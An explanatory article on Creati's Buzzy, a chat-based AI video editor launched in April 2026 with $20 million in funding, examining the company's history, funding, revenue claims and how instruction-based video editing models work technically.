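# Buzzy, Creati's chat-based AI video editor, and its $20 million funding

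## What did Creati launch in April 2026?

On 30 April 2026, Creati Gen AI Inc. (Creati) launched Buzzy, a browser-based video editor, and announced that it had raised $20 million in funding led by Redpoint Ventures, a venture capital firm. Buzzy changes an existing video according to requests typed into a chat box, such as turning noon light into sunset. Creati presented this way of editing as a new category of video editing in its press release, *Buzzy Unveils the World's First AI Video Photoshop* (2026).

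The label borrows from Photoshop, Adobe's program for retouching still pictures. A Photoshop user can paint out a lamp post and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. The same job is much harder in video, because ten seconds at 24 frames a second is 240 pictures, and the repair has to look right in all of them while people and the camera move. Visual effects artists have long done this with specialist software and a lot of handwork. Creati offered to replace that handwork with a one-sentence request for the change.

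In the release, Creati named two groups of customers: creators, who make videos for social media, often for a living, and small and medium-sized businesses and their marketing teams. It wrote that Buzzy offers more value to the second group.

### Video models and the products built on them

A video model is a neural network trained on large amounts of footage to produce new footage. The user steers it with a prompt, a written description of what should appear. Many current models also accept pictures, sound or existing video as a guide.

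Seedance 2.0, which the Chinese company ByteDance released in February 2026, is a good example of this type. ByteDance Seed, the team that built the model, reports in *Seedance 2.0* (2026) that it produces clips of 4 to 15 seconds, with sound, at 480p or 720p. On ByteDance's open platform, a user can attach up to three video clips, nine images and three audio clips to one request.

A model of this kind is called a base model when another company builds a product on it, as Creati seems to have done with Buzzy. Filmora's *Buzzy Now*, a review from mid-2026, lists Seedance 2.0 and Kling, another Chinese video model, as the models behind Buzzy's video generator, and GPT Image 2.0 as the model behind its still images. The review doesn't list a model for the editing feature. Filmora sells a competing video editor and recommends it at the end of the review, so its complaints about Buzzy deserve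 some skepticism, but it has no obvious motive to make up the list of models.

ByteDance says Seedance 2.0 can itself make "targeted modifications to specified clips, characters, actions, or plot elements", which is close to what Creati promised for Buzzy. Some of Buzzy's editing ability may therefore come directly from a base model, with Creati supplying the chat box, the choice of model and any processing of the request in between.

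### Generating, arranging and altering

People use the phrase "AI video editing" for three different jobs, which makes the products hard to compare.

Generation creates a new clip from a prompt or a reference image. Timeline editing is the film editor's traditional work of trimming clips, putting them in order, and adding music, captions and titles. Instruction-based video editing changes what appears inside a clip from a written request, without the user having to outline the area to change. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated video production, similarly distinguishes sequence-level editing, which settles which clips enter the cut and in what order, from frame-level editing, which "changes pixels inside a shot".

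Adobe sells all three under the name Firefly. According to its product page, *Prompt to edit video with AI*, a user can generate a clip from text, trim and rearrange clips on a layered timeline, or type a request in a separate Edit tab to remove an object or change a background.

Creati launched Buzzy for instruction-based editing. Buzzy can also generate clips, but Filmora found no timeline, trimming, audio mixing, captions or transitions in it. A business would need a second program to assemble several Buzzy clips into a finished advertisement. Filmora has a commercial interest in pointing out these gaps because it sells such a program, but its list is consistent with Creati's April release, which promised none of the missing features.

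A chat box is a poor guide to which of the three jobs a tool does, because a company can add one to a tool for any of them. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube previews AI-powered Conversational Editing*, reported on a YouTube feature that lets creators build and refine their projects in plain language, but that description doesn't make clear whether the software rearranges clips or changes the images in them. Buzzy itself has moved between these jobs since April. After the July 2026 relaunch, the listing on Product Hunt's *Buzzy* described an "infinite canvas" for making films of unlimited length.

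### The edits on offer

The release opens with small corrections. A user can remove people from the background, fix a speaker's eye contact or adjust the lighting.

In Creati's example for businesses, an owner pays an influencer to film a shoppable video, which viewers can buy from directly, and it sells well. A month later the owner has a new product in the same range. Instead of paying for another shoot, the owner asks Buzzy to replace the old product with the new one and keep the influencer's performance. In the release, Creati also suggests filming one advertisement and having Buzzy make ten versions for an A/B test, which shows different versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. The sample requests are to rephrase the presenter's script, give the background a more high-tech feel and put the brand's logo in a corner. Filmora also lists camera movement, character swaps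 and changes of style, such as turning a scene into Lego.

Creati sells all of this as one ability, though the edits differ a great deal in what they demand of the software:

- A logo in a fixed corner needs no video model at all. Any timeline editor can lay one over the picture.
- Removing a passer-by means inventing the wall or street that the person was hiding, and keeping it steady from frame to frame.
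- Replacing a product means matching the influencer's grip, the reflections and the shadows, and also getting the new product right. A video with a slightly wrong bottle in it is no use to the company that makes the bottle.
- A new spoken line needs a new recording of the voice and new mouth movements that fit it. ByteDance lists lip-sync errors, in scenes with several speakers, among the remaining faults of *Seedance 2.0*.
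- New lighting or a new camera angle alters nearly every pixel in the frame.

The Photoshop comparison also fits less well for changes to lighting and camera angle. If a user removes a passer-by, leaving the rest alone means that the pixels elsewhere should match the original. No pixel can be expected to match after a camera move, so the edit can only keep the same people doing the same things in the same room. Creati wrote that Buzzy applies changes "precisely at the pixel level", and used that phrase for eye contact, background figures and lighting alike. The release includes no measurements of that precision.

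### An agent that looks for ideas

Buzzy also includes what Filmora calls the Proactive Video Agent, which searches for inspiration, learns the user's taste and helps the user recreate viral videos, but does no editing. An agent is software that works through a series of steps towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each one. Filmora puts the agent's reach at more than 50,000 videos a day but cites no source. Creati left the agent out of the English release of 30 April.

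In December 2025, Buzzy announced a product of the same name on Business Wire, calling it the first "AI Viral Machine". That version analysed a customer's brand, scanned social media and competitors' advertisements for trends, and broke successful videos down into parts such as the opening hook and the pacing. It then generated a batch of variations for A/B testing, published them and used the performance data to make the next batch. The company presented it as an answer to a shortage of ideas and explicitly distinguished it from production tools. In April 2026, Creati launched a production tool, the chat-based video editor, under the same name. The editor's idea-finding agent appears to be what remains of the earlier product.

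### Why repair a clip instead of making another?

Ella Zhang, Buzzy's founder, presented the product as a way to reduce waste. "I throw away 95% of my AI-generated videos every day," she said in the release, because of "a single small blemish". Users usually try to fix a blemish by adjusting the prompt and running the model again. This replaces the whole clip, including the parts that were right, so the new one may have the correct hand but the wrong face. Zhang's alternative is to generate once, keep the nearly right clip and fix the fault.

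Others had made the argument before. PetaPixel's *Adobe Wants to Make Editing AI Videos More Like Editing Real Videos* (2025) quotes Adobe telling Firefly users in December 2025 that they were "no longer at the mercy of the next random generation". The investors' law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, wrote in its notice of the deal, *高锐助力投资人完成「Buzzy」2000万美元融资*, that Buzzy aims to end the era of "blind card-drawing", Chinese users' name for the problem. The phrase comes from video games in which players keep paying for random cards until they get the one they want.

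A 95% discard rate would mean generating twenty clips for each one kept. Zhang, who has a product to sell, was describing one person's working day and did not say how many clips the figure covers or what counts as a blemish.

ByteDance's tests give a rough idea of whether it is believable. For *Seedance 2.0* the company scored clips made from text prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and counted 3 or more as usable and 4 or more as satisfactory. These are the shares that passed on the three visual measures, for its own model and for Kling 3.0:

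| | Usable: Seedance 2.0 | Usable: Kling 3.0 | Satisfactory: Seedance 2.0 | Satisfactory: Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.6% | 82.8% | 67.2% | 28.2% |
| Following the prompt | 85.0% | 58.9% | 51.2% | 21.5% |
| Aesthetics | 96.3% | 91.1% | 61.7% | 43.6% |

A clip has to pass on every measure to be worth keeping, so the overall rate can be no higher than the lowest figure in its column. At the stricter standard, that means at most 51% for Seedance 2.0 and 21% for Kling 3.0. If the three scores were independent, the rates would be about 21% and 3%. They are probably not independent, since a clip with bad motion tends to look bad as well, so the actual rates should fall between these limits and those estimates. At the looser standard, at least 79% of Seedance 2.0's clips were usable on every measure, assuming ByteDance scored the same clips on all three.

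A demanding user could well discard most clips, and with Kling 3.0 might discard close to Zhang's 95%. A user who only needs usable footage would keep most Seedance 2.0 clips. ByteDance graded its own model against a rival on prompts it chose, so the general range is more trustworthy than the gap between the two models.

The case for repair depends on how many of the discarded clips have just one small, local fault. Patching a clip that ignored half of the prompt makes little sense. Zhang attributed all of the discards to a single small blemish, which would make every one a candidate for repair, but that claim comes from the same offhand remark as the 95% figure. ByteDance's pass rates do not show whether a failed clip had one local fault or many. The repair must also leave the good parts unchanged. Fan and colleagues warn that in video "local repairs can disrupt temporal consistency elsewhere".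 For example, a jacket that is the right colour in the repaired seconds may revert to the wrong colour in the ones that follow.

For filmed footage, the argument has a different and, I think, stronger basis. The alternative to fixing a filmed clip is another shoot, with a presenter, a location and a day's fees, and prompting can't recreate the performance that sold the product the first time. An edit could take several attempts and still cost less than a reshoot.

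### The wording of the release, and who repeated it

Creati's announcement says users can describe changes and have them applied at the pixel level "while affecting the rest of the video". Creati almost certainly meant "without affecting". Chinese press coverage on 24 April, six days earlier, said the rest of the picture would stay as it was. The Indonesian site Tirto and the Malaysian paper Kosmo both carried the same wording from PR Newswire's Asian service, so neither outlet introduced the error.

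The slip removes from the English announcement the one general promise most important to the Photoshop comparison. The announcement still promises, in its shoppable video example, that swapping a product will preserve the influencer's original performance.

Most English-language coverage restates the release, so it did little to clear this up. Pulse 2.0's *Creati Raises $20 Million To Launch Buzzy, An AI-Powered Video Editing Tool* follows the release almost point by point, including the ten versions of one advertisement, and cuts off the faulty sentence just before the mistake. *Redpoint Ventures and CCV Invest in Buzzy’s $20 Million Financing*, an English notice from the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, makes the same cut. Neither describes anyone trying the product. Several web pages say that Buzzy edits "precisely at the pixel level", but they copied that sentence from Creati.

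## Who built Buzzy, and what do the company's figures show?

Ella Zhang founded the company behind Buzzy in 2020 or 2021 and has changed its main product several times since. In the April 2026 release, Creati mentioned only one earlier product, Creati Studio, an app that makes marketing videos from templates. An older product, ZMO.ai, made pictures of nonexistent fashion models. Zhang's contact address in the release is still a ZMO address.

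Zhang began in hardware, as a core member of the founding team of Apple's AirPods, according to Pandaily's *AI Startup ZMO.ai Secures $8M in Round-A Financing*. She then worked at Google as a system architect for augmented reality, on projects including the Glass smart glasses. "I wasn't an expert in AI," she said in AIM Research's *The Imperfect AI That Helped Creati Hit $10 Million ARR*, a 2025 interview. She credited Apple with teaching her to talk to users in person instead of sending surveys. The company's expertise in computer vision came from her colleagues, who had published more than 40 papers in leading conferences and journals in the five years to 2022, according to Pandaily.

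The two founding dates may refer to ZMO.ai and its parent company separately. Pandaily and Qian's *AI Content Generator ZMO.AI Raises USD 8Mn in Series A Round* (2022) both give 2020 for ZMO.ai. A Chinese notice from Gunderson Dettmer, the investors' law firm, gives 2021 for the parent company, 感知阶跃 (Perceptual Leap). Zhang could have started the project a year before registering the company, though no source explains the gap.

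### From fashion models to video templates

ZMO.ai let clothing merchants skip photo shoots by showing garments on computer-generated models. Zhang saw a larger saving in letting brands put designs online before making them and start production only after orders came in. She told Pandaily that ZMO was discussing a partnership with Shein, the fast-fashion company.

In May 2022, while its product was still open only to selected testers, ZMO raised $8 million in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Hillhouse Capital led the round, and earlier backers GGV Capital and GSR Ventures also took part.

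Pandaily reported that ZMO could cut the cost of putting a product on sale by 80%, while Qian reported a cut of up to 20%. Both figures probably came from one Chinese statement that costs would fall *to* 20% of their previous level. Creati's revenue figures later changed in a similar way when translated into English.

ZMO.ai grew into a general text-to-image tool with 7 million monthly users, few of whom paid. "We didn't understand why people were using it," Zhang told AIM Research. She and her team interviewed more than 300 users and found that those with a pressing need were marketers, who wanted a steady supply of material for their brands. GetMeReferred's *From Rough Start to Million-Dollar Success*, a summary of a talk by Zhang, describes how she repositioned ZMO.ai as a mobile app for influencers and brands. This app became Creati Studio. AppGoblin's *Creati*, a page of outside estimates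 for the iPhone version, lists a March 2024 release.

Creati Studio works like a marketplace for video templates. Influencers make the templates, and when a shop owner uploads a photo of a product, the software puts the product into the influencer's video. Creati pays influencers when businesses use their templates, which gives them a reason to advertise the app to their followers. That brought in users cheaply, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Creati, an AI Viral Ideation Engine, is Leading this High-Potential Sector*, a promotional release from July 2025. In the same release, the company said it had trained its own model to keep products looking the same from frame to frame. Larger brands could use what Creati called AI Ambassadors, synthetic presenters who wear or hold the product while they talk.

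The app was for consumers as well as marketers. Its description on the App Store's *Creati* page first lists product templates for brands, then dating-profile photos, yearbook portraits and snapshots of the user in Antarctica. The company's user totals could therefore include both people who tried the yearbook filter once and shops that make advertisements every week.

### Three versions of Buzzy in seven months

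By mid-2025 Zhang was arguing that production was the wrong thing to sell. In the July release she described video startups paying agencies $70,000 to $100,000 for a launch video. The agencies told her that most of the money went on the idea and storyline. Buzzy followed from that argument when it first launched in December 2025 as the viral-idea tool described earlier. The company reported more than 10,000 waiting-list signups in a few days.

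Buzzy was still an idea tool on 20 February 2026, when Blockchain.News' *Buzzy vs Seedance 2.0* (2026) relayed posts on X promoting it for studying the structure of viral videos. Nine weeks later, the Chinese press was covering it as a video editor. In the April release, Zhang said the company made the new product because users "struggle most with fixing details" in both filmed and generated footage. In its December release, the company had said the core problem was ideas. Both problems can be real, but each time the company presented the one that its product addressed at the time.

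The timing suggests another reason, though Zhang did not give it. Seedance 2.0, which can alter parts of a clip, came out the same February, and a small company could then offer editing without first training its own video model.

The product changed again in July 2026. On 8 July the company promoted a new "infinite canvas" in Buzzy's *Seedance-2-5.ai Launches Seedance 2.5 Model* (2026). The canvas is a workspace without edges where users can spread out and move pictures, notes and clips. On 22 July the company presented the relaunched product on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software. One early user described putting a moodboard (a collection of reference images) and a rough cut on the same board and dragging clips into it. Zhang said the canvas came with more than 50 tools and more than 70 image and video models, and promised "20-minute blockbuster films" in place of 15-second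 clips.

Zhang also expanded the intended customers from the small businesses, marketers and creators in the April release to include filmmakers and studios, and put films and television commercials first. Editing was still available as one function of the canvas.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhang's April comment that canvas tools were too hard for most users. In the July statement she wrote that AI videos were entering "real production pipelines instead of being just a funny toy". That explains why she wanted professional customers, who might put up with a more complicated tool, but not how the canvas had become easier for the shop owner in the April release. She came closest to an answer when she said that an agent on the canvas speeds up the whole workflow. If the agent sets up most of the work from a typed request, a beginner may hardly need to touch the canvas. Zhang didn't make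 that argument, though, and one Product Hunt commenter complained of a canvas becoming "completely overwhelming" partway through a project.

There was also a commercial case for serving professionals, which Zhang did not mention in her statement. Higgsfield, a rival, gained a million users for its mobile app in two months but had trouble keeping them. The visual effects artists and marketers stayed, according to Sacra's *Orchestrating AI Video for Marketers*, and Higgsfield grew faster after focusing on them. Sequoia Capital announced in *Partnering with Preview* that it was backing another startup that combines an infinite canvas with a timeline for people who make films and commercials for a living.

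Buzzy promises unlimited length, but the company's July release gives the clip length of Seedance 2.5 as 30 seconds, so a 20-minute film would take at least 40 clips. The canvas can help a user keep track of them, but it is harder to keep the same actor, room and jacket in all 40. One user reported on Product Hunt that a main character "held up surprisingly well" across long scenes. Another could not tell where one scene ended and the next began, and asked for a timeline. A third, commenting in Product Hunt's later record, wanted to cut a longer video into short advertisements but found that the AI Edit feature accepted uploads of no more than 14 seconds.

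The company's wording about Seedance 2.5 could also mislead. It announced that its site had "officially launched" the model and praised it as an advance in Buzzy's own video lineup. The Seedance models are ByteDance's, but the company didn't mention ByteDance in its release. In 2025 Zhang's company had advertised a model trained in-house, and a year later it was advertising the number of models it offered.

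Product Hunt votes don't clearly show how the relaunch went. One record shows 338 votes and third place for the day. A later one shows 125 votes, 21st place and a note that the site had not featured Buzzy. The later record has fewer votes but more comments, so it may describe a second submission.

### The 2026 funding round

According to Gunderson Dettmer's Chinese notice, the round was larger than the $20 million that Creati announced. Cyber Creation Ventures, a Chinese venture firm, invested alongside Redpoint Ventures, and Shendu Capital advised the company. Gunderson Dettmer calls its two clients important investors in the round, so there may have been other investors. ENT Fund's portfolio page *Creati AI* lists a 2026 investment in "Creati AI (now 'Buzzy')", so ENT Fund may have been one of them. The two documented rounds, this one and the $8 million from 2022, total about $28 million,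 excluding the earlier angel money.

Two firms use the Redpoint name, and it is less clear than the release suggests which one led the round. Redpoint Ventures, a Silicon Valley firm, opened a Beijing office in 2005. According to F4 Fund's *Redpoint China Ventures*, the Chinese team has managed its own funds independently since 2016, and the investment-firm database Preqin also lists it as an independent spin-off. An investment by the Chinese firm would be little evidence of what the partners in California think of Buzzy.

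Redpoint China probably led the round, but neither Creati nor its law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, has confirmed this. Gunderson Dettmer ran the deal from its Beijing office and named the investor as 红点创投, the name Redpoint China uses for itself in the profile on Startup Intros' *Redpoint China Ventures*. The profile also describes a fund for ethnic Chinese entrepreneurs around the world, which fits Zhang. The name is not conclusive, because it is also a natural translation of the parent's name. Buzzy is not among the investments that F4 Fund lists for Redpoint China up to October 2026, but this is weak evidence against Redpoint China's involvement because the list is short and includes companies such as Zendesk, which are better known as investments of the American firm.

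According to F4 Fund, Redpoint China usually invests $500,000 to $10 million. If it led the $20 million funding and stayed within that range, the other investors supplied at least half of the money.

Accounts also disagree on what to call the round. Startups label successive rounds with letters, so the round after the 2022 Series A would normally be a Series B, and some coverage calls it that. ENT Fund lists the company at Series A. *AI Video Editor Buzzy Raises $20M for Advanced Editing Tools*, by de la Maza, calls the round a Series C. ENT Fund might be treating Creati as a new company and restarting the count, while a Series C would imply a round in between that no other source mentions. Because the sources use three different letters, the label doesn't help indicate the company's value.

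Creati disclosed no valuation, and neither did Gunderson Dettmer in its English notice. Calculating one from the $20 million requires knowing what share of the company the investors received. A 10% stake would imply a value of $200 million after the investment, and a 25% stake $80 million.

### Counting users and revenue

Creati's most impressive figures are for its older app, Creati Studio. In the April release, the company gave no user or revenue figures for Buzzy, which had only just launched as an editor. It used Creati Studio's success as a reason to take Buzzy seriously.

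Three days before that release, a Chinese trade outlet had published a larger user count in the headline of a founder interview, 白鲸出海's *靠AI生成视频拿下2500万用户的团队转做「视频修改Buzzy」,融资2000万美元* (2026). The main claims are:

| Date | Users | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 million downloads | $10 million annualized, in just under a year | AIM Research |
| July 2025 | No total | $13 million in "revenue" | News Channel Nebraska |
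| 27 April 2026 | 25 million users | None in the headline | 白鲸出海 |
| 30 April 2026 | Over 20 million users | $15 million ARR, reached within the first year | Creati |
| Spring 2026 | Over 10 million users within a year of launch | ARR once as high as $20 million | Gunderson Dettmer |
| After the round | No total for Creati Studio | $20 million ARR, described as current | de la Maza |

ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is current subscription income scaled up to a year. The Chinese notice describes ARR as 一度高达 ("at one point as high as") $20 million, which is a past peak, and doesn't give ARR at the time the investors signed. De la Maza reported this peak as the current level. Creati's $15 million is also a past figure, since the company wrote that Creati Studio had reached it within its first year.

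It is unclear when that first year began and ended. If it began with the iPhone release in March 2024, it ended in March 2025. Yet in July 2025 the company was still advertising $13 million rather than $15 million. Creati may count the year from a later date, such as the launch of video templates, or ARR may have fallen by July. The $13 million appears only in the headline of the July release, with no explanation of whether it means money earned or a monthly figure multiplied by twelve.

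The three figures from spring 2026 could all be true if ARR passed $15 million in the first year, peaked at $20 million and then dropped. But Creati did not publish its ARR for April 2026, which would show how the business was doing at the time of the launch.

#### Four ways to count a user

A company that reports only "users" could be counting downloads, registered accounts, people active in a given period (usually a month), or paying customers. Each group is normally much smaller than the one before it. Some people who download an app never open it, and some account holders may have left years ago. AIM Research's 10 million was a count of downloads. Creati did not define its 20 million, so part of the apparent doubling could come from switching from downloads to accounts, or from adding people who use the website.

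The company's 2025 figures for Creati Studio, 10 million downloads and $10 million in annualized revenue, suggest that few users paid. That is one dollar a year per download. The App Store page lists a yearly subscription at $39.99 and a weekly one at $8.99, or $467 over a full year. If every payer had bought the yearly plan, $10 million would require about 250,000 payers, or 2.5% of downloads. If they had all paid weekly for a full year, it would require about 21,000, or 0.2%. These are rough estimates, because the real mix of plans is unknown and the website may have charged other prices. Creatify (2025) reports $9 million in ARR and over a million marketers for Creatify, a separate company with a similar name, or at most $9 per marketer.

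#### How one good month becomes a good year

Annual recurring revenue (ARR), calculated here as one month's subscription income multiplied by twelve, is a fair forecast for a business whose customers stay, such as a firm with clients on annual contracts. The method works badly for an app that grows through viral templates and sells subscriptions by the week.

Suppose the app normally takes in $600,000 a month from subscriptions, but takes in $1.25 million in the one month when a template spreads across TikTok. Multiplying that month by twelve gives an ARR of $15 million, while income for the whole year is $7.85 million (eleven months at $600,000 plus one at $1.25 million). The company could truthfully say that it had "reached $15 million ARR" in a year when it earned a little over half of that.

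Weekly plans make the distortion worse. A customer who subscribes at $8.99 a week and cancels after two weeks has paid $17.98, but adds $467 to ARR if the company counts in the first week. The App Store page also lists packs of video credits at $19.99 to $79.99. These one-off purchases don't belong in recurring revenue, though startups sometimes include them when they annualize. Creati has not published its method, so readers can't tell how much of this applies to the $15 million.

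#### Estimates from outside

AppGoblin's estimates for the iPhone app in spring 2026 are far below the company's totals. AppGoblin estimates that the app had 1.2 million installs since release, 70,500 monthly active users, and less than $10,000 in monthly revenue. New installs were about 9,700 a month and falling. At that rate of revenue, the iPhone app would bring in less than $120,000 a year, which is under 1% of $15 million.

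The comparison is somewhat unfair to Creati. AppGoblin's page covers only one version of the product, leaving out Android and the website, where businesses may well do most of their spending. Its revenue figure is an estimate made without access to the company's accounts. The page also describes the app two years after release, when Creati had shifted its attention to Buzzy and the app's last App Store update was from December 2025. The app could therefore have done very well in 2025 and poorly in spring 2026.

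Growing from 10 million users in 2025 to 20 million by the end of April 2026 means adding an average of more than 600,000 a month, even if the first count was made in January 2025. If AppGoblin's estimates are even roughly right, hardly any of those users were arriving through the iPhone app by the spring. They must have come earlier, or through Android or the web, unless the two totals count different things. AppGoblin's estimates also imply that if ARR was still near $15 million in April 2026, nearly all of it came from outside the iPhone app.

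Business databases can't replace this kind of comparison. GetLatka's *How Creati AI CEO Ella Zhang grew Creati AI to $550K revenue* lists the company with $550,000 in 2025 revenue, five employees, a $1.7 million valuation and no outside funding. But Hillhouse and its partners had invested $8 million three years earlier, nearly five times that valuation. GetLatka's *How Creative AI-Studio CEO Ella Zhang grew Creative AI-Studio to $220K revenue* also lists Zhang as the head of a two-person studio with a description in French, most likely because the companies' names are similar.

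## How can a model change one thing in a video from a written request?

Creati has not published Buzzy's design, so this explanation is based on editors with published designs. Most of these editors use a video model that can already generate footage and has been further trained on many before-and-after examples. The model takes the original clip and the written request and produces the edited clip. If Buzzy sends its edits to a base model such as Seedance 2.0, that model probably works in a similar way.

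*SemantiScene-Edit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor of this kind, built at Nanjing University and the telecoms company China Mobile. It needs only a video and a sentence, so the user doesn't have to outline anything. Suppose the video shows a man in a blue jacket walking past a white wall, and the request is "make the jacket red".

### Reading the request and the video

The software first has to match the words "the jacket" to part of the picture. Chen and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also accepts images. It receives the request, up to four frames sampled from the clip, and a set of "queries", which are placeholder inputs with values learned during training. The model's outputs for those queries summarize the requested change in the scene. A small network then converts the summary into the form the video model normally takes as a prompt.

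In *VIVA*, Cong, Yang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) built a similar editor that gives the language model only the first frame. With that one frame, the score for following removal requests rose from about 2 to 8 out of 10, as judged by another AI model. When the model sees only a few frames, the summary may still leave out, for example, a second man in a jacket who crosses the picture between them.

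Separately, an encoder compresses the whole video into a latent, a much smaller block of numbers. Chen and colleagues use the encoder and generator from Wan2.1, an openly available video model. According to its technical paper, *Wan* (2025), the encoder shrinks height and width eightfold, keeps the first frame separate, and merges every four frames after that into one.

For a clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels, this leaves 21 latent frames of 160 by 90 positions, with 16 numbers at each position. That is about 4.8 million numbers in place of 224 million colour values. The generator then groups neighbouring positions two by two into tokens, the units it works on:

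21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens

Except for those for the first frame, each token represents a 16-by-16-pixel square over four frames, or 1,024 pixels. A token holds enough numbers to describe fine detail, but the network never handles individual pixels, so Creati's phrase "precisely at the pixel level" is a poor description of how a model like this works. A decoder turns the latent back into pixels at the end.

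Chen and colleagues run their editor on smaller clips than this, with at most 49 frames and a long side of 720 pixels. A clip at those limits is roughly 15,000 tokens and lasts two seconds at 24 frames a second.

### From noise to a red jacket

The generator is a diffusion transformer, a neural network that turns random noise into a video latent in repeated small steps. Chen and colleagues train it by a method called flow matching. For each training example they take the latent of the correctly edited video and mix it with noise:

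z = (1 − s)·y + s·n

Here y is the latent of the edited video, n is random noise of the same size, and s is the noise level, a number between 0 and 1. The mixture is z. When s is 0, z is the clean edited video, and when s is 1 it is pure noise. As s rises, z moves in a straight line from y to n, and the velocity v of that movement is the same all the way along:

v = n − y

The network predicts v from the mixture z, the noise level s, the latent x of the original video, and the request summary c. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared difference between its prediction and n − y over all the examples.

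When a user asks for an edit, there is no y yet. The software starts from pure noise, has the network predict the velocity, and moves a little way back along the line:

z_new = z_old + (s_new − s_old)·v_predicted

The new noise level is lower than the old one, so the term in brackets is negative and the step moves away from the noise and towards a video.

One number in the latent, somewhere on the jacket, might start at a random value of n = −0.4, while the right shade of red corresponds to y = 0.8. The correct velocity is then n − y = −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. With steps of 0.25, the first update gives −0.4 + (−0.25)(−1.2) = −0.1, and the next three give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

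One big step would be enough only if the network's first prediction were perfect, and it can't be, because the request allows more than one result. Suppose "red" means a bright red at 0.8 in half of the training examples and a darker red at 0.6 in the other half. The prediction with the smallest average squared error then leads to the midpoint, 0.7, which gives a velocity of −1.1. One full step would land on 0.7, a shade found in neither half of the examples. Over a whole picture, this averaging shows up as blur. With small steps, the network makes each new prediction from a jacket that is already partly formed, so the result can end up at one of the two reds. Chen and colleagues take 20 steps, using a more refined update than the one above.

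For the white wall, the right answer is already among the inputs. Combining the two equations above gives v = (z − y)/s. On the wall, the edited video should equal the original, so y = x and the correct velocity is (z − x)/s. The network has to learn to calculate this for the wall and a different velocity for the jacket. No part of the procedure copies the wall from the original, so prediction errors can alter it. If the last prediction for a spot on the wall is off by 0.04 and the last step is 0.25 long, that spot ends up off by 0.01. The same can happen at any of the 4.8 million numbers.

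No part of the procedure outlines the jacket, either. The network links the request to areas of the picture through attention, an operation in which each token draws on information from other tokens and from the request. In *Reasoning to Align*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that training usually corrects these links only indirectly, through errors in the output, and they found that the links tend to stay coarse. An editor with coarse links could turn the man's scarf red along with his jacket.

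A common setting called guidance can make such spillover worse. With guidance, the network usually predicts the velocity twice, once with the request and once without it, and the software multiplies the difference. Chen and colleagues set the multiplier at 6. Multiplying the difference helps make the jacket properly red, but if the request also shifted the wall slightly towards pink, guidance would amplify that shift too.

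Chen and colleagues tested the closest published equivalent of the jacket example, a request to turn a black swan pink. Their editor recoloured the plumage and kept the pond and the plants. Kling O1, a commercial model given the same request, also changed the shape of the neck and the look of the feathers. The researchers chose the example themselves, but it shows the kind of fault to look for.

### How the original video gets in

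Chen and colleagues give the model the original video by joining it to the noisy latent channel by channel. Each position in the latent then holds 32 numbers instead of 16, with 16 for the video in progress and 16 for the original at the same place and time. The number of tokens stays at 75,600, so this adds little computation. Cong and colleagues use the same method because it gives the network an exactly aligned guide to the original's layout and motion.

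That alignment is ideal for the jacket, which stays in the same place. It should help less with a new camera angle, which Filmora lists among Buzzy's edits. When the camera moves, the piece of wall that was in the top left corner shifts to another part of the frame, so the network has to get it from another token.

The model can also receive the original video as extra tokens, placed before the tokens of the video it is generating. *In-Context Learning with Unpaired Clips for Instruction-Based Video Editing* (Liao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and marks the added tokens with a noise level of zero so that the network treats them as clean footage. The two videos then don't have to line up frame by frame, which is useful when an edit moves things around.

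Adding the original video to the sequence increases computing time, because full attention compares every token with every other. For the clip above, 75,600 tokens require about 5.7 billion comparisons in each layer of the network. Adding the original doubles the tokens to 151,200 and quadruples the comparisons to about 22.9 billion. The rest of the network's work only doubles, so the whole step takes between two and four times as long. *Wan* reports that attention takes up to 95% of training time when a sequence reaches a million tokens, so for very long clips the step would take close to four times as long. Liao and colleagues note that Lucy Edit, an editor from the company Decart, joins channels instead, which keeps the sequence short.

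A different approach is to edit one frame as a still picture and have a video model apply the change to the rest of the clip. Image editors are more advanced than video editors, and a user could reject the still without waiting for the video. But one frame shows the jacket from only one side, so the model has to make up the back when the man turns around.

In *Scaling Instruction-Based Video Editing with a High-Quality Synthetic Dataset*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a system of this type, called Ditto, to produce training examples. Ditto failed on things that first came into view after the edited frame. They trained an editor on the examples that passed their checks, and it handled such things better than Ditto did.

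### Putting the original pixels back

The wall would change a little even if the network made no mistakes, because the whole picture passes through the encoder and decoder, and the compression loses detail. In *Wan*'s comparisons, other models' encoders blurred the area around the lips and distorted or lost written characters, while Wan's own did better. Losing detail in the presenter's mouth or the label on the bottle would be bad for an advertiser.

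The cure is compositing, which visual effects artists used long before AI. The software makes a mask, an outline of the jacket in every frame, and combines the two videos pixel by pixel:

final = m·edited + (1 − m)·original

The mask value m is 1 on the jacket and 0 on the wall. Where m is 0, the result is the original pixel. *CoT-Edit* (Liang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) automates the procedure. A language-and-vision model identifies the object the user means and draws a box around it in several key frames. A second network turns the boxes into an exact mask for each frame, and a third makes the edit. The software then keeps the edited picture inside the mask and the original video outside it.

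With a method like this, Creati could truthfully promise that every pixel outside the edit stays the same, at least until the finished file is compressed for upload. Creati has not said whether Buzzy uses such a method.

Compositing depends on the mask, which often has to cover more than the object itself. If an edit turns a man's blue jacket red, sunlight reflecting off the jacket should put a faint red tint on his chin and the wall beside him, and any shop window he passes should show a red jacket too. A mask that covers only the jacket would leave the reflection blue, while one wide enough to include the window and part of the wall would make the model redraw both. Replacing the jacket with a long coat would also change the man's shadow on the pavement several feet away.

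Edges cause another problem because a pixel on the border of the sleeve already mixes blue cloth with white wall in the original footage. If m is 0.5 there, half of the old mixture stays, and the red sleeve gets a thin bluish fringe. Hair, fingers and motion blur also produce mixed pixels. Liang and colleagues found that masks made from boxes were unstable for thin structures and for objects mostly hidden behind something else. To correct this, they feed information from the editing network back into the masking network.

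When the camera moves, the mask has to follow the jacket in every frame, and the new jacket has to move exactly as the old one did, including every small shake in handheld footage. If the redrawn sleeve lags by a pixel or two, it appears to slide over the arm.

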